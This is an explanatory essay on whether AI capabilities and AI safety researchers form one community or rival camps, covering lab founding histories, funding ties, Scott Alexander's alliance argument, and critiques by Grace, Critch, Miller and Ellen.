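# AI Capabilities Research and AI Safety Research: One Community or Rival Camps

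## How the two groups came to overlap

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better. Safety research aims to keep them from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch is alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue what people intend. Much capabilities and safety research happens at a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers in the two fields often share employers, funders, founders and friends. Some of them think this overlap is a strength and others think it is a serious mistake, and they have argued about it since at least 2017.

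The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners whose main worry is catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of its members came to it through one of two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalists formed around the web forum LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them concluded that AI was one of the most important problems to work on. The community's greatest fear is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a TIME profile of the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defined as AI that can do practically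 any cognitive task a human can.

### The "fossil fuel community"

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist with many readers in the AI safety community, described the overlap on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists all considered themselves part of one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety". Everyone would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI already works like this because capabilities work is "poorly differentiated" from safety work. As evidence, he pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which he counted as the two biggest capabilities companies.

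The comparison stings because many safety people believe that an unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align one, and that the best hope is to delay superintelligence until somebody does. To someone who believes this, helping to advance AI looks like the opposite of the plan. Alexander mentioned a kinder reading, which he thought "superficially plausible", that building AI and aligning it are complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. But the question he said he heard most often about his AI posts was why the movement did not behave more like environmentalists, with lawful hostility towards the companies. Its members could lobby for regulation, or at least show some disapproval of friends who take capabilities jobs.

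He thought the case for turning on the companies was slim and did not recommend it, mainly because the companies most open to shame were the ones that cared most about safety. As part of his argument, he wrote that the best capabilities companies "got started by AI safety proponents, for AI safety related reasons". The founding documents and grant records support his claim about who the founders were much better than his claim about why they started the companies.

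### Who founded the labs, and who paid

DeepMind came first. Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers in London, and in 2010 they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), on the mathematics of agents that learn to act optimally in unknown environments. (Alexander dates it to 2007, but the official record gives June 2008.) Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, since many people found the idea "completely bonkers". He also led the company's technical team on AGI safety. Hassabis, quoted by Alexander, said that as superintelligence came close it might be best to pause work on performance and have the world's best minds analyse the system's limits.

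So DeepMind did have founders who took the danger seriously, but it is less clear whether they founded it because of the danger. TIME describes the original mission as solving intelligence by developing AGI and then using AGI to solve humanity's problems, which is a capabilities mission with a benevolent purpose. Alexander suggested that the founders hoped to gather the talent in one careful place so that nobody would have to race, but he labelled this speculation.

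DeepMind's early investors had different motives, and some were concerned about safety. According to a book review of Sebastian Mallaby's Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel invested in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, and had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had been sceptical about AI risk until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He became an early backer of DeepMind and a member of its board. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he described his philosophy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". This did not last long, because the company ran into funding constraints and its founders sold it to Google in 2014.

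OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors including both men, Amazon Web Services and, again, Thiel. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. A headline that Alexander cites described OpenAI as a company Musk had founded to make sure AI did not destroy the world.

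The founders also wanted AI to be spread as "broadly and evenly" as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted their statement the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that Tallinn co-founded. In that copy the sentence ends "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's own site today it ends "as possible". It is unclear why the two differ. Both versions describe a lab that means to advance AI and worries about doing it badly. Alexander found OpenAI the hardest of the three to explain on safety grounds, since founding a second lab probably started a race with DeepMind.

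The overlap is best documented in a grant made a little later. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which works on effective altruist principles, explained why it had recommended $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Under the deal its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that OpenAI's work at the time was mostly "on advancing the state of the art in technical AI research", and this was part of the attraction. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to organisations in industry that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, pushing the state of the art and employing top talent, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that if such AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more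 influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

The page ends with the disclosure that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

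Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, an eighth of the OpenAI grant. The blogger Ben Hoffman had complained about the disproportion that spring in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that it also gave OpenAI the public endorsement of a funder known for caring about the risk. OpenAI was already over a year old and its donors had committed more than thirty times as much, so later critics who blamed the grant for OpenAI's existence overstated its role. A respondent in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* called the idea a misunderstanding, and recalled Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in. The same respondent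 was vaguer about what the seat achieved, saying that Karnofsky had been "holding space" for safety and governance concerns, and influence on a board is hard to prove. Hoffman's point about endorsement still holds, since it never depended on OpenAI needing the money.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to have been founded for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its former vice president of safety and policy, started the company at the beginning of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Fortune (2023) reported that the group had grown disillusioned with strategic and cultural shifts at OpenAI. One former employee told the magazine that Altman's and Greg Brockman's talk of safety often seemed "just a fig leaf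 for business concerns". People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. These accounts come from people who left OpenAI or people close to them.

Anthropic's first investors came largely from the same circle. Tallinn led the $124 million opening round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined it. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the next round, worth $580 million. Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million came from rationalists and effective altruists. This is his estimate, since Anthropic's announcement lists the investors without the amounts, but it is believable because they include Bankman-Fried, two people from his FTX circle, and Tallinn. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, also seems to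 have been an early angel investor, according to a 2026 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, which Jones relayed in *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO and founder*.

Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company from the start. But in announcing its first funding round, Anthropic (2021) quoted Dario Amodei on the goal of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and listed both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 among the team's past work.

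Alexander left out how safety researchers came to build GPT-3. A critical history, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, covers this through long excerpts from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, though it doesn't claim to be balanced. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. They started by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something that could hold a real conversation about human values, but existing language models were too weak, so he and other safety researchers helped train bigger ones, which led to GPT-2. When it became clear that larger models might be dangerous, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and hold back the release, which would give the company a lead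 and time to use it. GPT-3 followed in 2020, ten times larger than any comparable earlier model. Each step had a safety rationale, and the result was one of the decade's biggest advances in capabilities.

### Three questions that get run together

As a matter of record, safety and capabilities people mostly form a single community among founders and early funders, but much less so among other researchers. The critical history notes that, unlike Altman, Alec Radford, who built the first GPT model and led the later work alongside Amodei, never publicly committed himself to safety work. In 2022 Alexander thought that most AI researchers outside safety were students, academics or open-source contributors who were at best sympathetic to safety.

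Alexander's evidence that the two groups are "poorly differentiated" was about which companies employ safety teams. It doesn't show whether the two kinds of research can be told apart, because one company can employ people who do very different work, as a hospital employs surgeons and accountants. That depends on what a piece of work does, regardless of who did it or who paid for it.

People who work on AI safety also disagree about whether to recommend capabilities jobs and socialize with capabilities researchers, or to show disapproval. Although this is a question about what to do, most of the disagreement comes from different predictions, such as whether pressure would slow the careful labs and leave the careless ones ahead, or whether safety staff change the labs they join.

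The people involved in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI clearly belonged to one community, since several of them shared a house. Open Philanthropy could also tell the two kinds of research apart, and it classed most of OpenAI's work as capabilities research. Neither fact settled whether it should make the grant. Open Philanthropy concluded that it should get closer to OpenAI because the lab was at the frontier, while Hoffman objected that the grant lent the funder's good name to such a lab. A reader could accept every fact on the grant page and still agree with either.

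Projects by the same people in the same building can also differ in whether they count as capabilities or safety research. Training a language model ten times larger than its predecessors is capabilities research on almost any definition, and the critical history quotes the opening of the GPT-3 paper to make that point. RLHF is harder to classify. It is a method for getting a system to do what people want, which is close to the definition of alignment, but it also helped turn GPT models into a product a company could sell. Amodei worked on both, so knowing that he belonged to the safety community does not help classify either one.

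Tallinn's position is the hardest to fit into two camps. He met Amodei through MIRI, funded Anthropic's start, and said in 2023 that it was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. But he had thought from the beginning that founding it was "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up. By the time he spoke to Semafor, he had decided that his investment strategy had failed and that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models, including Anthropic's. He said of the dangerous work Anthropic's staff were doing, "I'm not sure if anyone should be," and he was disappointed that the company had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on new AI research.

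## The case for staying one community

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the relationship between the safety community and the labs as "a sort of alliance" and asked whether safety people should keep it or turn on their partners. He framed this as a choice between cooperating and defecting, terms from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting against a cooperative partner than by cooperating. Alexander argued that the safety community's situation is different, because defecting would leave it worse off by its own standards, even if it cared nothing for the companies.

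### What the alliance provides

In 2022 Alexander thought a shaming campaign like the climate movement's would hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic most. He considered them the companies most capable of shame, because they had made safety part of their culture, mixed with safety people and took their arguments seriously. Their leaders might slow down, or their employees might grumble and quit, while companies a little behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, carried on. This is the start of the race argument, the claim that slowing the more careful developers passes the lead to less careful ones. Even without a race, there would be reason for caution, because the campaign would fall hardest on people who were already listening.

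The companies also give the safety community funding and access to models. Many had safety teams, and Alexander denied that these were "just window-dressing". He thought they did good work, and that the companies funded them well and gave them the latest models because they liked AI safety. Access would be harder to replace than money. A philanthropist can pay a researcher's salary, but a researcher who wants to study an unreleased model, or watch how a model changes during training, needs the company's permission. Safety researchers disagree about how much alignment work needs the newest models, and those who think theory comes first will value this access less.

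Safety research also needs recruits. Alexander thought that AI researchers outside safety generally liked AI research and were mostly neutral to positive about safety. If the safety community tried as hard as it could to stop AI research, these researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. A few might still switch to safety, but recruiting them would be harder.

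Recruits from capabilities research are especially valuable to safety research because it is a much smaller field. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. If 100 capabilities researchers move to safety, safety research doubles and capabilities research shrinks by 1%. If a campaign instead shames those 100 into leaving AI altogether, capabilities research still shrinks by 1%, but safety research gains nobody. These numbers are made up, but any large gap between the fields gives a similar result. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that alignment needs decades of work and that superintelligence will arrive much sooner, because doubling a small field would not make up for the lack of time.

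Friendly companies might also help to write the rules. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get everyone to agree on a policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. If Demis Hassabis slowed DeepMind down near superintelligence, as he had suggested, perhaps other companies would join him. Large drug companies have learned to live with the US Food and Drug Administration because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists and their smaller competitors can't, and Alexander even imagined the labs welcoming regulation for the same reason. A law that let only three big companies do AGI research, and made them do it slowly, would satisfy the alignment community and delight the companies. His libertarian side hated the idea, but he would accept it if necessary. So the alliance he defended was compatible with slowing AI down. He was also open to other rules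 that could slow research without directly attacking the companies, such as rules on using people's writing as training data.

Compared with all this, Alexander called the argument for betrayal "pretty slim, actually", because he expected that the safety community would damage the companies closest to it, find it harder to damage those further away, and lose the advantages it already had. But the only gain he weighed here was harm to companies. A campaign could also change what voters and legislators want, and earlier in the same essay he noted that the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. Someone who expects public pressure to produce similar rules will not find the case slim. Katja Grace, who studies how AI may develop, also disputes that opposing the labs would count as "defection".

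### Building planes and stopping crashes

Some people go further and deny that there are two sides. In the aeroplane comparison that Alexander mentioned, building AI and aligning it are parts of the same job.

In aviation, nobody expects safety engineers to keep away from designers. Engineers who study crashes need real aircraft to study, designers need to know why the last design failed, and airlines will not buy unsafe planes. If AI is like this, a safety community that cut itself off from capabilities researchers would know less about the systems it worried about, and the people building those systems would hear about the dangers later.

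The comparison with aviation holds up for many faults. A model that ignores its instructions or makes up facts is a worse product, so a company has its own reasons to fix it, and RLHF made models easier to steer and to sell. The comparison is much weaker for the danger that most worries the safety community. Aviation became safer partly because one crash did not bring down every other plane, so people could learn from it. People who think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone expect no second attempt. Commercial pressure would not help much either if the fault stayed hidden until the system was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because customers would have had nothing to complain about.

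People who accept the comparison have little reason to look down on a friend who joins a lab. A plea on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many members of the safety community use, asked people not to criticise those who "sell out" to the labs, though it distinguished between safety roles and capabilities roles. Alexander's readers proposed disapproval only for the friend who goes into capabilities research, so someone could follow most of the plea and still disapprove of that friend. The distinction also protects less than Alexander's alliance does, because a lab that employs both kinds of researcher may take offence when outsiders treat some of its staff as respectable and others as a disgrace. It also assumes that people can tell which kind of job a friend has taken, and that safety staff do some good inside a lab. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has written about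 whether they do.

### Capabilities researchers as future allies

Alexander worried about the reputation of a whole movement. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, made a similar point about single conversations, in response to a proposal to get the top AGI researchers to stop. He imagined a safety advocate who blames a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse and then asks him to join the opposition to progress. The researcher tells the advocate to go away. Byrnes thought this would be worse than useless, because the researcher would think he had already heard the argument and that it was stupid, and would be less willing to listen when somebody later made a better version of it.

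Byrnes wanted the top researchers to stop, at least until there was more progress on safety, and said he might wish for it if he had a magic wand, but he objected to people directly trying to bring it about. He preferred good teaching, gentle arguments in good faith when the subject came up, and research that would make the case for danger more rigorous, if the danger was real. He accepted that some reasonable people had engaged with all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%. He also worried that a hostile movement would attract people who enjoy sabotaging enemies, who he thought have almost nothing in common with the people the cause needs.

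Byrnes thought it might be fine to be more direct with a researcher who is already convinced that AGI is likely to end in disaster. That exception covers many people in a community where safety advocates and lab staff are often friends. It includes Alexander's imaginary friend, who knows the arguments and takes the capabilities job anyway. Byrnes's worry is therefore a strong reason not to berate strangers, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet among friends.

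Byrnes was predicting how people would react, and he offered no data. Andrew Critch, who has worked at MIRI and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, offered something closer to a case study in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch used to find the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thoughtful even where he disagreed. He recalled that between roughly 2015 and 2020, numerous safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public opinions on AI risk had become much worse, and he blamed many of LeCun's opponents for lowering the quality of the discussion around him. He regretted not having spoken up. His account is plausible, but it rests on one man's impression of another. LeCun might have reached the same opinions if everyone had been polite, since he worked for a company with a large stake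 in AI and had disagreed with the safety community from the start.

Critch also thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much. Its products and public statements made it an easy target, and he feared companies would learn from its treatment to say less about their work, leaving the public less aware of the risk. This differs from Alexander's point about shame because the criticism discourages openness whether or not the company feels ashamed.

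Critch took this position even though he thought humanity had about a 20% chance of surviving the next fifty years and that AI would probably play a crucial part in its destruction. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from deploying AI models at scale or training large ones at all. He had doubts about the timing of protests that May, but said peaceful protests were often a good response to concerns that nobody had properly addressed. So a person can expect catastrophe and favour harsh rules for a company while thinking that vilification makes things worse.

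### Enmity, conflict and catastrophe

In March 2026 Critch made the argument more general in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, claiming that promoting enmity can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. He distinguished enmity from conflict. Parties to a conflict may search hard for a solution that suits them both, while enemies generally don't. He defined promoting enmity as drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely, which people can do without lying or hating anyone. If someone privately asks Alice whether the leaders of two groups hate each other and she says she isn't sure, she is not promoting enmity. If she posts on social media that one leader hates the other and wants to destroy him, she is promoting it strongly, even if she believes what she wrote.

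This matters because it changes what people expect from each other. Looking for a deal takes effort, so it makes sense only if the other side is likely enough to want one. If Alice values the effort of looking at *c* and a deal at *g*, she should look only if she thinks the chance that Bob is open to a deal is greater than *c*/*g*. Critch gave the extreme case, in which Alice becomes convinced that Bob's utility function, a measure of how much he values each outcome, is the negative of her own. Whatever helps one then hurts the other, so there is no deal to find.

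Critch's public example was a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't think they would, but he was more troubled that hardly anyone had asked whether saying so helped. In the comments he added that Yudkowsky was promoting enmity towards both Hegseth and Dario Amodei, and so setting their two camps against each other. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky's post was confusingly worded, and read it as a warning to world political leaders in general.

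Several of the commenters' objections apply directly to the safety community and the labs. One commenter argued that enmity is often one-sided. If the labs already treat safety advocates as enemies, advocates who keep treating the labs as friends may do worse than if they fought back. Another added that fighting back can give the stronger party a reason to negotiate. A third imagined a group that harms others while sincerely believing it helps them. Anger may rouse the victims when a neutral statement of disagreement would not, and the victims can stir it up honestly by pointing to the group's negligence.

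The commenter who had raised the point about one-sided enmity agreed that hostility from the victims could have benefits but thought it would still have costs. It would become harder to show the first group its mistake. The victims might do a lot of hostile things that achieved nothing, and the first group might hit back and win.

Another objection concerned honesty. One commenter thought it obvious that relations between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei went beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend summits assuming that company leaders can work together, and some governance plans depend on that assumption. If people avoid discussing bad relations between leaders for fear of promoting enmity, those plans may rest on a mistake. This is a serious problem for Critch's advice, because the people trying to arrange cooperation between labs most need to know about hostility between them.

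The bluntest commenter wrote that no compromise was possible with people who insisted on building something likely to destroy humanity, and that they were enemies if they wouldn't stop voluntarily. Others answered that he should condemn what the researchers did without telling them what kind of people they were. A researcher who is told that he is evil may start to act that way, and someone who might have persuaded him may decide not to try. The first commenter replied that he wasn't trying to persuade researchers. He argued that convincing one to quit delays AI only to the extent that the replacement is less competent.

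His reply weakens the case for gentle persuasion, but it weakens the case for shaming individuals at least as much, because a researcher who leaves out of shame is just as replaceable. It does not affect Alexander's point about recruits, because a capabilities researcher who moves into safety adds something there even if someone else fills the old job.

In at least one case, hostility has turned into violence. According to the Techdirt opinion piece *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a co-founder of the San Francisco Bay Area protest group Stop AI abandoned its commitment to nonviolence and assaulted another member. The group worried that he might get a weapon to use against AI researchers, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill everyone. The case shows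 that the danger is real, but it is less clear that talk of enemies caused it. Critch shares much of the fear of extinction but draws the opposite conclusion from it, and Alexander had ruled out violent or illegal tactics from the start. Critch said that it was hard to judge how much any statement promotes enmity, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm.

### What the position concedes

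The case for one community does not depend on trusting the labs. Alexander noted that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy, and he didn't know whether the ideals of DeepMind's founders still had any power. He thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic was building what it had warned against. He also admitted that the alliance had no agreed purpose. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. Staying friends with the labs keeps options open, but those options are worth less if nobody knows how to use them.

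Scott Alexander expressed doubts about OpenAI's promises in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published in March 2023. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil announcing that it had consulted the top environmentalists and would do everything they wanted, but only in the future, when climate change started to be a real threat. An environmentalist might be grateful for the statement and still notice that the company was producing oil. Akash shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, where one reply urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Promises to be careful later are part of what the alliance is supposed to secure, so their reliability matters to both Alexander's argument and his critics'.

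Much of the argument rests on facts that people can check. Staffing, budgets and access to models would show whether the labs still treat their safety teams as well as Alexander thought they did in 2022. Surveys can measure whether AI researchers are friendly to safety, and repeating them after a protest campaign would give some idea of whether it drove researchers away, though other events would also affect the result. People can also test the promise that the companies will help with rules by checking whether they support rules that go against their own interests.

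Critch's argument that enmity could lead to catastrophe is much harder to test, because nobody can observe the quarrels that would have happened if people had chosen their words differently. Some of the disagreement is also moral rather than factual. Someone who believes a friend's new job may help to kill everyone might think it wrong to celebrate it, even if every survey showed that celebrating helped recruitment.

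## The case for treating capabilities researchers as the other side

Four months after Alexander's essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). The essay is mostly about whether developers have reason to race, but in one part Grace discusses friendship and asks whether opposing the labs would betray anybody. She objected to an account of the alliance in which safety people cooperate by not asking for slower progress and defect as soon as they ask, though she did not regard capabilities researchers as enemies.

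She argued that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and that many of them agree AI might do it, so somebody who pushes for caution is helping them get what they want. She added that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so making them move more carefully takes nothing that belongs to them. She asked why cooperation should require safety people to hide what they want, while capabilities people keep their side of the bargain by building dangerous AI. She thought the difference in power might explain this arrangement, but that in that case nobody should call it cooperation, or call the weaker side dishonourable for using what power it has.

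Grace accepted that the people in control of AI development might react badly. She wanted safety people to describe that worry as "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect", because talk of defection implies that ordinary morality favors the labs. She also thought that safety people who describe caution as betrayal may teach capabilities researchers to see it that way. She compared this to describing every evening with your friends as cheating on your partner, who may then reasonably feel hurt by something harmless.

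This changes less in Alexander's argument than it might seem to. The benefits he listed, such as funding and access to models, were already things the companies could take away, and Grace did not show that losing them would do little harm. She did remove the suggestion that safety people owe the companies their silence, which matters to anyone who has kept quiet out of loyalty. She also pointed out that only the AI safety community could betray this friendship, so the many other people with a stake in what happens could push for slower progress without betraying anyone.

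Grace's claim about rights depends on how dangerous the work is. She conceded that things would be more complicated if the researchers were confident they wouldn't destroy the world and she merely disagreed. But the median researcher in surveys at the time put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, and she asked how any responsible person could then be confident in their own judgement that the work was safe.

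### How many researchers share the fear

Grace has run the largest of these surveys four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part in the 2023 round. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

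Those two figures appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the gap is a reason for caution about any estimate from volunteers.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least 25%.

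Nobody can calculate such probabilities from past cases, and the answers depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098, a difference AI Impacts could not fully explain. The exact 51% figure therefore deserves little weight, but Grace's argument requires only that many researchers take the danger seriously.

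AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It thinks staff at frontier labs are probably underrepresented in the sample, because their companies publish less and less at those venues. But their opinions matter most to Grace's claim.

Some lab staff have given their own estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with twelve current and former lab employees, which the Czech site SMARTmania described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva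 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Neel Nanda said at least 10%, and called that number absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that too many came from safety teams. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about capabilities researchers, though they are good evidence that safety staff are frightened.

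Researchers can also fear a catastrophe without wanting to slow down. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. As Portfolio reported, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A newer Cybernews poll, covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, found that nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed, but it had only 103 respondents. Grace is right that most researchers would welcome caution if it means more safety research, which 72% of AI Impacts' respondents supported. About a third would welcome a slowdown, while another third want faster development.

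### The call for stigma

Other critics think researchers are more to blame if they share the fear and carry on anyway. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made this case in forum comments after Nate Soares of MIRI urged people to state their technical judgements about AI risk more bravely. Miller wanted them to state moral judgements just as bravely, and to call the people who lead, fund, staff and defend the AGI industry evil.

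Miller's argument is partly about credibility. Most people who believed that somebody was threatening their children would denounce that person and rally others against him. If safety advocates say that an industry may kill everyone's children but stay on friendly terms with its staff, he thought, ordinary people will conclude that they don't mean it. He suspected that many advocates hold back because lab staff are their friends and housemates, and share traits they admire. He also thought persuasion had been given a fair chance. Safety people had talked politely with AI developers for a decade, and some had joined the companies, while capabilities pulled further ahead and salaries made it harder to leave. Critics warned that his language would polarise people. He agreed, and said the time to do that was while advocates still had some leverage.

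Miller allowed that, after a period of shame and ostracism, lab staff could redeem themselves by exposing what they had seen and joining the opposition.

Grace had also listed stigma as a possible way to slow AI, but she wrote about stigmatising risky actions, while Miller wanted to stigmatise the people. Several of his readers would not go that far. One was willing to call the work evil, and the goal of an AI company among the worst possible, but would not say the same of a promising young researcher. He cited a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans and his wife Berurya tells him to pray instead for an end to their sins. In a related discussion, another participant supported stigma for people who build frontier systems but not for others associated with AI, such as engineers working on self-driving cars or people trying to stop the dangerous work.

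Miller's credibility argument is the hardest part of his case to dismiss because it doesn't depend on changing any researcher's mind. But it is a claim about how the public judges sincerity, and he supported it with an analogy to parenthood rather than evidence about how people react to AI campaigners. An audience might also dismiss someone who calls his former friends evil as a crank.

### Ellen's case against safety jobs at labs

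Miller also condemned safety staff at the companies, because he regarded their work there as performance and public relations. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) gave four reasons for thinking that a safety researcher does more harm than good by joining DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

One argument for treating capabilities researchers as the other side is that safety staff cannot catch up with them. Safety staff are looking for general methods to contain what models do, while engineers at the same company make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Another argument is that safety research helps capabilities research. Engineers can build more useful products with methods for inspecting and aligning models, and colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to develop it.

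Ellen's third reason is competitive pressure. He pointed out that DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable. Managers at such a company can tell employees to do work they never signed up for and fire them if they refuse. His only example involving safety researchers was a second-hand report about DeepMind that he said he could not confirm. His last reason is safetywashing, which means presenting capabilities work, or a company that does it, as safer than it is. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

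Some of these reasons apply beyond the labs. If general methods for containing AI cannot keep up, much safety research at universities and nonprofits is hopeless too. The safetywashing argument is specific to the labs, and it implies that the more sincere and talented a safety researcher is, the more credit the company gets for employing them. Ellen said he would rather see less talented, sketchy-looking people join the labs.

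A commenter replied that if a careful person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safetywashing will continue almost as effectively. Ellen answered that the choice need not be made by one person alone. He wanted the organisations advising the community to act together, by no longer recommending lab jobs and by saying publicly that the work had turned out to be bad. One refusal changes little, but he thought a joint refusal would make a whole community aware that the work might need restricting.

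### The dispute over the job board

Ellen was thinking particularly of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on effective altruist principles and runs a job board that many people in the safety community use. In 2023 Ellen complained to its staff that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without a warning. They removed one software engineering job that looked closer to capabilities work than its original advertisement had suggested. But when Ellen later published the argument, a staff member named Benjamin replied that a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

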